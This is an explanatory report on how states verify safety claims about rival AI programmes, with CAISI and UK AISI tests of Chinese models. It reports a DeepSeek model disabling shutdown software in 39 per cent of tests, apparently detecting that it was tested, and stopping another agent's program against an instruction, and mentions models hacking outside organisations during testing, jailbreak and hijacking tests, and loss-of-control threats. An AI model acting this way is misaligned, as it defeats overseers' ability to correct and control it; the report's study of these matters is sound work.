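# Verifying safety claims about a foreign state's advanced AI programme

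## What outside observers are asked to judge

Verifying a safety claim about a foreign AI programme means gathering evidence that makes one party more or less confident that another party's claim is true. These claims come from a state or its developers and concern what their AI can do, how they safeguard it, how they tested it, or what they refrain from building. Much of the thinking on verification comes from nuclear arms control. Most of the evidence concerns the United States and China, because they run the leading programmes.

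If the Chinese government announces that a Chinese company's newest model has passed its safety tests and is safe to deploy, officials in Washington have to decide how much to worry. They have the announcement, perhaps a page of test scores, and access to the model if the company sells it online. They do not know who chose the tests, whether the version on sale is the version that passed, or what else is running in China's data centres.

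If Washington announced that an American model had passed its tests, officials in Beijing would likewise not know what the tests required. On 3 August 2026 the White House said it had finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models, but it did not disclose the document, the testing metrics or a starting date, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reported that the White House had still not released the text more than a month later.

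### Who builds the AI and who watches

A national AI programme includes companies, state laboratories and the armed forces. Companies have done the most to advance the technology: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in the United States, and firms such as Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek in China. State-funded laboratories are less conspicuous. US government-sponsored research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory already have AI and cybersecurity projects, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Military and intelligence work is the hardest to observe.

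The commercial and government parts of an AI programme also overlap. Anthropic worked with US intelligence agencies to test its Mythos model on sensitive government computer systems, according to an American official cited in *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (Finley, 2026). Even if a company is entirely honest about the product it sells, a rival government may still not know what an intelligence service does with the same model.

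Intelligence agencies have the widest reach of any outside observers, but they seldom show their evidence. In September 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese firms of industrial-scale "distillation", or training a model on the outputs of someone else's. China's foreign ministry called this unfounded accusations and smears (Stan, 2026, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*). The same week, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an article calling two American models, Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, a serious risk to Chinese infrastructure. Chen gave no example of an attack (Stan, 2026, *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat*).

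AI security institutes are government bodies that test models. The American one signed agreements in May 2026 that let it evaluate companies' models before release (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). By November it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had no permanent head, and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said the White House had asked the center's staff to report to it informally (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). The center's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Chinese authorities began building a state-led safety benchmark in July 2026, but *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) mentions concerns about data leaks and false answers rather than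 catastrophe.

CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* notes that other governments do not want to depend on companies' own claims or on classified American assessments, so Japan leads a G7 safety project while the European Union and a United Nations panel work on their own standards. Independent researchers fill some of the gaps. They have no spies or subpoena power, but they can publish everything they find.

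### Training, chips and weights

A modern AI model is mostly a very large set of numbers called weights. During training, the developer feeds in text, images or other data, and computers repeatedly adjust the weights to improve the model's outputs. A further round of training, called fine-tuning, shapes how the model behaves, for instance by teaching it to refuse certain requests. Inference is running the finished model to answer questions or do work.

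All of this takes specialised chips, which operators install by the thousand in data centres, large buildings with heavy power supplies and cooling. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the biggest models of 2025 took tens of thousands of advanced chips and cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The resulting weights are computer files. Once a developer publishes them, as the makers of open-weight models do, others can modify or run the model for thousands of dollars.

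The usual measure of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations it uses, in units called FLOP. If 20,000 chips each perform 400 trillion useful operations a second for 100 days (8.64 million seconds), the total is about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Half as many chips would reach the same total in 200 days, and a developer can split one run among several data centres, so no single building has to look large enough for the whole run. The total is also an imperfect guide to danger, because better algorithms get more ability out of each operation, and recent "reasoning" models do much of their computing after training, while they work on an answer.

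An evaluation tests the finished model. The tester might ask it for help with a laboratory procedure, have it try to break into a practice network, or tell it that it is about to be switched off and observe how it responds. Outsiders would like to know where the chips are, how their owners use them, and what the resulting models can do, as the *Summary* (2026) from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety group, puts it. They usually have only a fraction of this information.

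### Four kinds of claim

"Tested and safe to deploy" combines several claims, which an observer has to separate because different evidence bears on each.

A capability claim concerns what a model can or cannot do, and even people on the same side can disagree about one. Senator Mark Warner, citing the head of the NSA, told a hearing in June 2026 that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours rather than weeks. The official who spoke to Finley said more narrowly that the model identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, which does not mean that it could exploit them in that time. A foreign analyst reading both statements would have two different estimates of the same American model. Claims that a model lacks a capability are even harder to verify. Harack and colleagues point out that a state can prove it has a capability by demonstrating it, but no single demonstration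 proves that it lacks one.

Safeguards claims are about the training, filters and controls that keep a capable model from doing harm. Observers easily confuse them with claims about capability, since a model that refuses to help with an attack may still be able to. In October 2026 Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety group, ran 34 evaluations of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash model, reported in AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026). The model did better than earlier V4 models in several tests, including blackmail scenarios. But after a warning that shutdown was imminent, it disabled the shutdown software in 39 per cent of tests. When testers explicitly told it to allow shutdown, the figure fell to 2 per cent. A developer could truthfully quote the second figure alone as evidence that the model allows shutdown.

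Fangcun took no money, free computing or private access from DeepSeek and used the same interface as any paying customer. This supports its independence but limits what it could examine. Fangcun also cautioned that the model often appeared to detect that it was being tested, so it may behave differently in ordinary use.

In a process claim, a developer or government describes which tests it ran, when, and with what result. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), the research firm SemiAnalysis looked at 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released since 2021. It could match published safety results to 31 of them, or 3.6 per cent, and only nine of the models had results out by launch day. The companies may have tested many more in private, so the count measures only how much an outsider can check.

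American claims about process are also hard for outsiders to check. Under Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, security agencies measure models' cyber abilities against a classified benchmark, and developers can volunteer to give the government up to 30 days' access before their models go to the first outside partners. The NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists objects that nobody outside can catch errors. It is concerned with domestic credibility, but the objection is stronger coming from Beijing, which cannot see the standard at all.

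A state may also claim restraint, saying that it is not building a certain kind of system, not training above a certain size, or not copying a rival's models. China's denial of the distillation charge is one such claim. But in September 2026 Washington had no Chinese promise on the pace of development to check, because Beijing had dismissed American calls to slow down (Rao, 2026, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*). Claims of restraint are the hardest to support, even for a state that is telling the truth, because it can open one team's work to inspectors but will struggle to show that no other team exists.

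### Which capabilities count as catastrophic

Three abilities of AI models give one state reason to fear another, unlike most faults in these models, such as a wrong answer or a leaked address. The first is the ability to help with biological weapons, either by guiding an amateur through making a known pathogen or by helping a state's scientists design a worse one.

Observers are also asked to judge the risk of large cyberattacks, for which the evidence is more concrete. Chen Yixin was alarmed by a model's usefulness for finding vulnerabilities and developing malware. An attacker who can do both quickly could target many power grids and hospitals. How much any one model changes this is debatable. More than 100 security experts and executives wrote to the US government in June 2026 that the Mythos models are "quite good" at finding flaws and weaponising them but not uniquely so, according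 to the Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026).

The last is a system that escapes its developers' control. It evades monitoring, resists shutdown or pursues aims nobody gave it, and is capable enough that people cannot easily stop it. Fangcun saw a minor instance when DeepSeek's model stopped another AI agent's program to free up memory, despite an instruction not to interfere with it. That incident was not catastrophic, but the same disposition might be in a much more capable system with access to real infrastructure.

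Harack and colleagues also include chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons and extreme social manipulation among the capabilities that governments might ban or take under their own control.

### Two ways to be wrong

An observer can believe a false claim and miss a real danger, or disbelieve a true one and raise a false alarm.

A government that misses a danger in a rival's AI programme will not patch the systems that the rival's model can break or stockpile vaccines, and it may keep observing limits that the other side has dropped. This matters even if the rival is not hostile, because an engineered disease or a runaway AI system would spread across borders.

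False alarms may do as much harm as missed violations. Harack and colleagues describe two routes from an AI race to war. An arms race can become so expensive and frightening that fighting starts to look better than carrying on, or one state may attack early because it expects the other to become too strong later. They quote the strategist Thomas Schelling, who wrote in 1960 that a nation close to an overwhelming surprise weapon might have reason to give it up, if it could, simply to forestall a desperate first strike. Giving it up only helps if the other side believes it, so a government that wrongly rejects a true claim of restraint removes this reason for restraint.

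Alarms can also do harm at home. In June 2026 the US administration, citing a potential security issue, ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and the company disabled them for every customer to comply. Anthropic argued that the concern did not justify the order. Security experts wrote to the government that the order could help America's adversaries more than it hurt them, because defenders had lost good tools.

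If officials ask for more proof before they act, they will raise fewer false alarms but miss more violations. Only better evidence reduces both errors. How much proof they ask for depends on how much a missed violation would harm them. States delayed the Chemical Weapons Convention for decades, until they had solved the problem of verification. They accepted the Biological Weapons Convention without a verification protocol, partly because the great powers doubted that secret violations would seriously threaten them. Harack and colleagues expect AI to be closer to the chemical case because its strategic value may be high.

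### What changes at the border

A safety regulator can take a great deal for granted within its own country. American officials crash-test cars, analyse and publish the results, and set national standards. ABC News contrasts this with AI, where Washington has mostly asked companies to police themselves. Yet a government that prefers voluntary arrangements can still compel companies within its jurisdiction, as Anthropic found in June. Beijing could not have ordered Anthropic's models switched off, and Washington has no such power over DeepSeek.

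Foreign observers have no right to enter a laboratory and no power to compel records or testimony. The United States and China held talks on AI in 2026, but talks alone do not give either side access to the other's data centres. Without access, even basic facts are hard to confirm. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) lists among the main difficulties of testing another country's model making sure that it is the right model, and not a tamer one prepared for the test.

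Both sides have secrets to protect. The state being inspected worries that inspectors will learn about its weapons, trade secrets or weak points. The inspecting state hides how its spies get their information. It also hides some of its test questions, because a developer who has seen them can train a model to pass.

The state being inspected also has a motive to mislead observers. It can use its intelligence services to deceive a rival, whereas a company that cheats a domestic auditor has to hide from its own government. Scher and Thiergart plan for a state that does this. Harack and colleagues use the cryptographic term "covert adversary" for a party that follows the rules only when it might get caught breaking them.

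Secrecy is an unreliable sign of guilt. In the 1990s, Saddam Hussein kept obstructing UN weapons inspectors partly because he feared that what they learned about his security apparatus would help foreign powers attack his regime. Many governments took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, but American-led search teams found no stockpiles after the 2003 invasion.

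## Restating a safety claim so that it can be checked

Suppose the US or Chinese government announces, "No model we operate can attack a company network unaided, and each is tested before deployment." An analyst in the other country could not check this claim without first settling what most of its words mean.

"We" might mean the government alone, or its companies and armed forces too. "Operate" might leave out open-weight models, which strangers run. "Can" is harder to interpret, because what a model can do may depend on whether its safeguards are on. According to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), two OpenAI models took over a simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The institute, a British government body, had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the result does not show how they behave in public use.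 Two people could honestly give opposite answers about the same model if one takes "can" to refer to the product on sale and the other to the bare weights.

Company networks also differ in how well they are defended. According to Digital Journal's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), Zero Energy imitates the systems of a company that produces sensitive commercial research. It has fairly strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to take over the institute's earlier target, a small, weakly defended network.

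If "deployment" means public release, a promise that a model will be "tested before deployment" leaves out everything the developer does with the model before release. That period can be dangerous too. *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026) cites disclosures from the summer of 2026 that systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each hacked outside organisations during testing.

Chinese observers have similar trouble with American assurances. Anthropic at first gave only selected institutions access to Mythos, and added guardrails before releasing it to the public. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, a commentary from Tsinghua University in Beijing, Dong calls this a claim to the moral high ground.

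### From an assurance to checkable claims

A claim can be checked only if an outsider could in principle obtain evidence that it is false. For this reason, *Verification for International AI Governance* sets aside agreements that are solely about beliefs or intentions. A promise never to use AI against foreign companies may help to build a norm, but no inspection could confirm it. An outsider could check a statement that a particular model failed a particular break-in test on 3 March, because the test leaves records and someone else can repeat it.

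*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) already applied this idea to companies. It noted that even developers who want to make verifiable claims may lack the means to do so. One of its questions was how a developer could verify that competitors were not cutting corners.

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same problem between states. The Safe AI Forum published the paper in November, and its twelve authors include Americans, Chinese and Europeans. Their scheme turns a governance goal into concrete claims, then verifies them through three complementary approaches, which the paper calls oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based.

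The names suggest what each approach relies on. In the network example, oversight would rely on people, such as inspectors who watch the break-in test and read its records. Proof would rely on technical evidence that is convincing even if the supplier is untrustworthy, such as a cryptographic fingerprint, which can show that the model in service is the same file as the model tested. Infrastructure would rely on the chips and data centres needed to train or run a large model.

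One approach would not be enough. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that an inspector standing in the same room as a computer learns essentially nothing about its computations without special tools. A fingerprint can show that two files match, but not that there is no third file. A count of chips shows how much computing a state could do, but not what it is actually computing. Shih and colleagues note that the available mechanisms vary in maturity, and that finding arrangements both countries accept will take further research and testing.

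### Correct and complete

Most verification schemes begin with a declaration, in which the state or its developers list what they have and what they do with it. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, want verifiers to check that declarations are correct (everything in them is true) and complete (they leave nothing out).

Suppose a state declares twelve models and describes two of them falsely. A verifier who examines six of the twelve, chosen at random, has a 77 per cent chance of picking at least one of those two, and examining all twelve makes it certain. But if the state also has a thirteenth, undeclared model, the verifier will not find it by sampling the list. Finding it requires a search that covers the whole country and any computers the state rents abroad.

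Harack and colleagues describe how verifiers cope with this. Verifiers build the process around declared sites and activities, where the state has made definite statements. They look separately for omissions and inconsistencies, which also deters cheating. They also rely on some inputs being finite. If a state owns a million AI chips and the verifier can account for the work of 950,000, at most 50,000 are free for a secret project.

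Fifty thousand chips is still a lot. If each performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, together they could carry out about 1.7 × 10²⁶ operations in 100 days, two and a half times the training run calculated in the previous section. The calculation also assumes that the figure of one million is right. A state might make chips in secret, although it cannot use the same money and skilled labour for both known and hidden production.

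### Rules on models, data and code

Baker and colleagues set the broad goal of verifying that large-scale AI development and deployment follow agreed rules on models, data and code. "Large-scale" means using thousands of high-end chips over several months. "Data" includes the training material, what users type and what the model answers.

Many policies can take this form. A duty to test for dangerous abilities becomes a rule about the model's test results. A duty to block dangerous requests becomes a rule about inputs and outputs, and a halt in development becomes a rule that no new model with higher performance should appear. In each case, most of the verifier's work is to find out which models, data and code the developer really used and then run tests on them.

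A state could cheat in four ways: it could misdescribe a training run, describe one truthfully and hope nobody notices that it breaks the rules, run an undeclared job in a declared data centre, or use an undeclared data centre. A rational cheat will pick the method least likely to be detected, so the overall chance of catching it is roughly the lowest of the four. If the chances of detection are 95, 90, 90 and 30 per cent, the state faces about a 30 per cent risk of being caught.

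A state might split a violation among several methods, keeping each part below the threshold. Baker and colleagues suggest a buffer, such as setting the threshold for each part at half the threshold for the whole.

Baker and colleagues' goal does not necessarily cover a company's general cybersecurity or ownership. They leave open which organisation should do the verifying and how to punish a violator. They also exclude small-scale computing, partly because monitoring it would intrude on ordinary users' machines. This exclusion matters for the network example, because training a model that can break into companies may take thousands of chips, while a single break-in may take very few. They acknowledge that a frontier model may not have to run at scale to be dangerous.

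They also treat whether obeying a rule makes anyone safer as a separate problem. A model can score below the agreed limit on a test that measures the wrong thing. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026) goes further, arguing that some of the claims regulators now want verified cannot be verified by observing a model's behaviour, however extensively. It calls for evidence about the model's internal mechanisms, which schemes built around chips and inspections mostly do not supply.

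### One assurance as six statements

A verifier can use these distinctions to ask the government to replace its claim with six narrower ones. These are written on the assumption that the government keeps a register of every large model its companies, laboratories and armed forces run.

| Statement | Evidence for it | Who holds the evidence | Available without consent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The register correctly describes each model and how its developer trained it. | Weights, training code and data, records of the run | The developer | Rarely. Anyone can examine published weights, but they do not come with a full training history. |
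| With safeguards off, no registered model takes over the agreed test network in 20 attempts. | Results of a test that the verifier runs or watches | The developer has the model; the verifier may have the test | Yes for open-weight models. For models sold online, only with safeguards on. No for internal models. |
| The model in use is the model that took the test. | Matching fingerprints of the weights | The developer and the data-centre operator | No. Querying a public service gives only hints. |
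| Testing ended before anyone put the model to work, inside or outside the developer. | Dated test reports, usage logs, staff testimony | The developer, and perhaps its home regulator | In part. Release dates are public, but internal use is not. |
| The declared data centres did no large AI job outside the register. | Chip logs, measurements of power and network traffic | The data-centre operator | Very little. Satellites show the building but not the computation. |
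| No undeclared data centre or scattered stock of chips could train or run another such model at scale. | Chip sales, satellite images, power records, informants | Chip suppliers, power companies, intelligence agencies | In part, but a search can miss things. |

The developer or its data-centre operator holds most of the evidence for the first five statements. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that publishing more of it is not enough, because many safety details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. It recommends outside auditors with deep, secure access. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from its scientific advisers, also concludes that developers' reports on themselves do not replace external checks. But an auditor who answers to Beijing may satisfy Chinese regulators without reassuring anyone in Washington, and Beijing would have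 the same doubt about an American auditor.

MIRI suggests requiring that the code and weights tested be verifiably the same as those used in training or deployment, to stop a state from submitting a less dangerous model for the test. Technical researchers have begun to work on separate items in the list. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), for example, concentrates on whether declarations of computing are accurate and whether known clusters are doing any undeclared computing.

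Even the precise-looking statement about 20 attempts leaves room for doubt. If a model fails all 20, its true success rate could still be as high as 14 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Lowering that limit to 1 per cent would take about 300 straight failures. Both calculations assume that the attempts are independent and that the model was trying to succeed. Even a 1 per cent success rate might be enough for an attacker who can run the model thousands of times.

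### How much states could verify

In a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack and colleagues are fairly optimistic about checking such statements in the future, but not today. They sort possible agreements into five families and judge how verifiable each would be today and after five years of serious work.

States could already verify that they were pooling resources for a shared project. They could also verify the sharing of chips or knowledge of AI risks, if the sender accepts some risk of misuse. Rules on what data centres compute are unverifiable today but should become verifiable within five years. A joint system for detecting and responding to emergencies might become verifiable in the same period. The prospects are worst for rules on AI-enabled weapons, where verification would remain limited even then.

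The network example depends on rules for data centres, so on this assessment no state could fully verify it now. One way to verify it would be to install simple monitoring hardware in data centres and set up a neutral facility where both sides could run tests on secret data without seeing it. Harack and colleagues think hardware attached outside the chips might take as little as several months of focused effort, whereas new features inside the chips would take years. They also conclude that a state working alone, with its satellites and spies, could not reliably verify another's compliance with AI regulation.

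These conclusions rest on deliberately pessimistic assumptions. The report assumes that developers can spread training across many sites with little loss of efficiency, so verifiers have to watch small data centres as well as large ones. It also assumes that better algorithms will rapidly increase what a given amount of computing can do, that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that future treaties will impose detailed rules even on that work. A method that works under these conditions should also work under easier ones.

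However, none of the assumptions is about the quality of the tests. AI capabilities were still outpacing evaluators' ability to measure them in 2026, according to MIRI. The forecast also depends on governments choosing to do the work. Baker and colleagues are more cautious about the hardware, and expect that cheats could circumvent it until research makes substantial progress. They consider whistleblower programmes and staff interviews closer to ready, but cannot say how well these would work.

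### Enough evidence, soon enough

No arrangement will bring certainty, and arms-control treaties have never required it. George Shultz, the US secretary of state, told the Senate in 1988 that there was "no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification" but that the new treaty on intermediate-range missiles had the measures it needed. The usual standard is adequate verification, which means that a scheme would detect a significant violation in time for the other side to respond. A scheme can miss minor breaches and still be adequate, provided that they would not change the balance between the parties.

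Baker and colleagues mention 90 per cent confidence in compliance as a level that a verifier might accept. Whether a verifier can reach that level depends on what it believed beforehand and how good its checks are. Suppose Washington puts the chance that Beijing is cheating at 30 per cent, and its checks would catch cheating 80 per cent of the time and never raise a false alarm. If the checks find nothing, the chance of cheating falls to (0.3 × 0.2) ÷ (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7), or about 8 per cent, which meets the standard. If the checks would catch cheating only 30 per cent of the time, finding nothing lowers the chance only to 23 per cent. Beijing would make the same calculation about Washington, perhaps starting from a different estimate.

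"In time" is the harder condition for AI. How often nuclear inspectors have to visit depends partly on the break-out time, which is roughly how long a state would need to make a weapon. Similar reasoning would apply to a secret training run. Say inspectors visit every 90 days, need 30 days to analyse what they find, and report to a government that takes 60 days to act. If a 100-day run begins just after a visit, the response comes 180 days later. By then the state has had 80 days to copy and hide the finished model's weights, which are files.

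The capability may also arrive with little warning. Less than eight months passed between the first takeover of the AI Security Institute's weakly defended network and the announcement that two models had beaten its much harder one. Another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every attempt at the harder network. This evidence comes from one test and a handful of models, but a yearly inspection could easily have missed the whole change. A treaty that named the weakly defended network from April as its test would have needed rewriting by December.

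One remedy, suggested by Baker and colleagues, is to test models at regular intervals of training compute or benchmark performance instead of on fixed dates. If tests are scheduled by compute and a developer doubles the number of chips on a run, the next test comes due in half the time. This works for declared runs, where someone is tracking the compute or benchmark results, but the verifier still has to find hidden runs early.

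The time available also depends on the response. Stopping a run requires detecting it before it ends, but preparing for its results may still be possible afterwards. Baker and colleagues doubt that any agreement could hold back a given capability indefinitely, because chips and algorithms keep improving and violations become easier each year. They see verification mainly as a way to understand the newest capabilities, and use them for defence, before they spread. On this view, a warning about the company network would be timely if it gave defenders enough time to find and fix the weaknesses that the model could exploit.

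## Testing the models a state's developers release

Anyone can test a model whose weights are public without asking its developer or the developer's government. Several leading Chinese companies publish their models' weights, so American officials can gather some evidence without spies or treaties. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small testing body that changed its name in autumn 2026, has published assessments of Chinese models since 2025. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) began doing so in 2026.

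Officials in Beijing can learn less from released models, because American companies keep the weights of their best models private. A Chinese laboratory can download gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI. But in a comparison CAISI published in December 2025, gpt-oss solved 43 per cent of the problems in a standard software benchmark, while OpenAI's closed GPT-5 solved 63 per cent. A tester who judged American AI by gpt-oss alone would therefore have underestimated it.

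### How CAISI tests a Chinese model

CAISI downloads the weights and runs the model on cloud servers it controls, so the developer never sees the questions and cannot substitute a better-behaved model when it recognises the tester. A foreign tester can use this method to be sure it has the right model, at least for the version the developer published.

Testers then need to run the model properly, since a badly configured model looks weaker than it is. CAISI (2026) used the developer's recommended settings when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. It then ran GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and its results matched those DeepSeek had reported. A serious mistake in the set-up would probably have lowered CAISI's score.

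Small choices in how a model is tested can change its scores considerably. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) used a compressed version of the model because Z.ai, a Beijing company, appeared to serve that version to its own users. It also used Z.ai's preferred wording for mathematics questions. Without that wording, the model scored 5 to 10 per cent lower on those tests.

Matching one score does not rule out every problem. A multiple-choice science test reveals little about how well a model works as an agent, taking many steps and using software tools. CAISI gave all the models the same basic agent program and a fixed computing budget, which makes the comparison fair but may understate what the models can do.

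CAISI adds tests that developers have not seen and so cannot train a model to pass. In CAISI's private PortBench, a model has to rewrite a working program in another programming language, and hidden checks determine how much of the new version works. CAISI also used a set of abstract puzzles from ARC-AGI-2 that only a few outside parties may have seen.

### Turning results into one score

A model might get 90 per cent on one test and 44 per cent on another, and a simple average would depend heavily on how hard the tests happened to be. CAISI combines the results with item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. It treats each AI model as a student and each task as an exam question. Every model has an ability, θ, and every task has a difficulty, δ. The chance p that the model solves the task is

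p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ turns any number into a probability. When ability equals difficulty, θ − δ is zero and the model succeeds half the time. The chance of success is 73 per cent when ability is one unit above difficulty and 12 per cent when it is two units below. A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the record of which models solved which tasks. For its DeepSeek report, CAISI used 35 models and 16 benchmarks in five equally weighted fields: cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

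The formula is easier to use when written in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure: p / (1 − p) = e^(θ − δ). If two models attempt the same task, δ cancels out, and the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference in their abilities. CAISI rescales the abilities so that a 400-point difference corresponds to a tenfold change in odds.

DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260. The 460-point difference means that V4 Pro's odds of solving a task are lower by a factor of 10^(460/400), or about 14. On a task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time, V4 Pro's odds are about 1 to 14, a chance of roughly 7 per cent.

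The same difference can almost disappear on easier tasks. If GPT-5.5 solves a task 99 per cent of the time, the formula predicts that V4 Pro will solve it 88 per cent of the time. Both models scored 96 per cent on problems from a Princeton mathematics contest, but on PortBench GPT-5.5 scored 78 per cent and V4 Pro 44 per cent. Someone could therefore make two models look equal by choosing tests that are easy for both.

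CAISI predicted the 7 per cent from the fitted formula and did not observe it directly. The formula uses a single number for a model's ability at every task, though V4 Pro is plainly better at contest mathematics than at rewriting programs. On the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, where the two models scored 79 and 46 per cent, V4 Pro's odds of success were lower by a factor of about four, not 14. Averaging over easy and hard tasks shrinks such ratios, which explains some of the difference, but a single ability score may also fit these models imperfectly.

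### Eight months or two

CAISI expresses the gap as a capability lag by finding the earlier American model that performs about as well. It matched V4 Pro with GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old.

The disagreement does not imply that DeepSeek reported anything false. CAISI reproduced the one DeepSeek score it used as a check, and the two differed mostly because they counted different tests. DeepSeek selected the benchmarks in its report, while CAISI committed to its set beforehand and so could not drop the ones on which V4 Pro did well. CAISI was more selective in one chart, which showed DeepSeek's chosen tests beside tests from CAISI's set on which V4 Pro trailed, but the eight-month estimate uses the whole set.

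Changing the tests moved the estimate by six months, far more than the statistical margin of error. CAISI gives V4 Pro's score as 800 plus or minus 28. American models gained about 460 points in the eight months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, or nearly 60 a month, so 28 points equal about two weeks of progress.

CAISI's figure is the better guide for a government worried about dangerous abilities, because an attacker needs a model to do hard tasks it wasn't specifically trained on. A company that wants routine code might reasonably give more weight to DeepSeek's figure. But even CAISI's overall figure is a poor measure of danger, because cybersecurity makes up only a fifth of it, the same share as high-school contest mathematics.

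A lag in months can also stay the same while the difference in ability grows. American models improved unusually quickly in cybersecurity in April 2026, so an eight-month lag then meant a larger gap in ability than it would have in a slower year. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* presented the V4 Pro result as evidence that Chinese models were losing ground. Within weeks, another Chinese developer released a model with a shorter lag.

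### GLM-5.2 and its safeguards

Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. Overall, it was about as good as GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and in cybersecurity it performed similarly to Opus 4.6, from February 2026. Z.ai had placed its coding ability between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but on PortBench CAISI found it significantly weaker than even the earlier Opus 4.6.

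The results on safeguards were mixed. CAISI sent GLM-5.2 thirty requests for help with hacking, each with an openly malicious purpose. The model refused most of them, even when the testers added the most effective of 30 public "jailbreaks", which are forms of words meant to get around a model's refusals. But it never refused when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software without stating any bad intention, so a criminal could avoid most of the refusals by leaving out the motive.

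GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biological questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models in the comparison, though less often than other Chinese models. The results show that it had a weaker barrier to misuse than the American models had, but CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so the results do not show how much they would help someone trying to make a bioweapon.

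The model did better at resisting hijacking, in which someone hides instructions in an email or document that an AI agent reads. None of the 31 public attacks that CAISI tried succeeded in the main test. A year earlier, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, agents running DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as leading American ones to follow such instructions. That model also complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. (NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is CAISI's parent agency.)

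Z.ai published no results of its own for GLM-5.2 on hacking ability, hijacking or safeguards, so CAISI had no developer's claims to verify there and was supplying the first evidence.

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) provides a check based on another government's tests of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best models from four months earlier. In longer attacks on simulated networks, it matched a model from almost seven months earlier, though UK AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. UK AISI had measured lags of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

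| Chinese model | Whose tests | What they measured | Comparable American model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | Benchmarks it selected | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 | About 2 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | Five fields | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI | Short hacking tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Overall ability | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
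| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Cybersecurity | Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI | Short hacking tasks | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI | Attacks on simulated networks | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

UK AISI thinks its set-up slightly underestimates open-weight models, because it did not try to get the most out of each one. It uses the lag between closed and open-weight models to estimate how long defenders have before an ability limited to closed models becomes available without the same safeguards, so overestimating the lag is more dangerous than underestimating it.

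### Kimi K3 and the value of two tests

Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. One week later, the British and American institutes jointly published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Moonshot had not yet published the weights, and the institutes ran only some of their tests because of how the company hosted the model.

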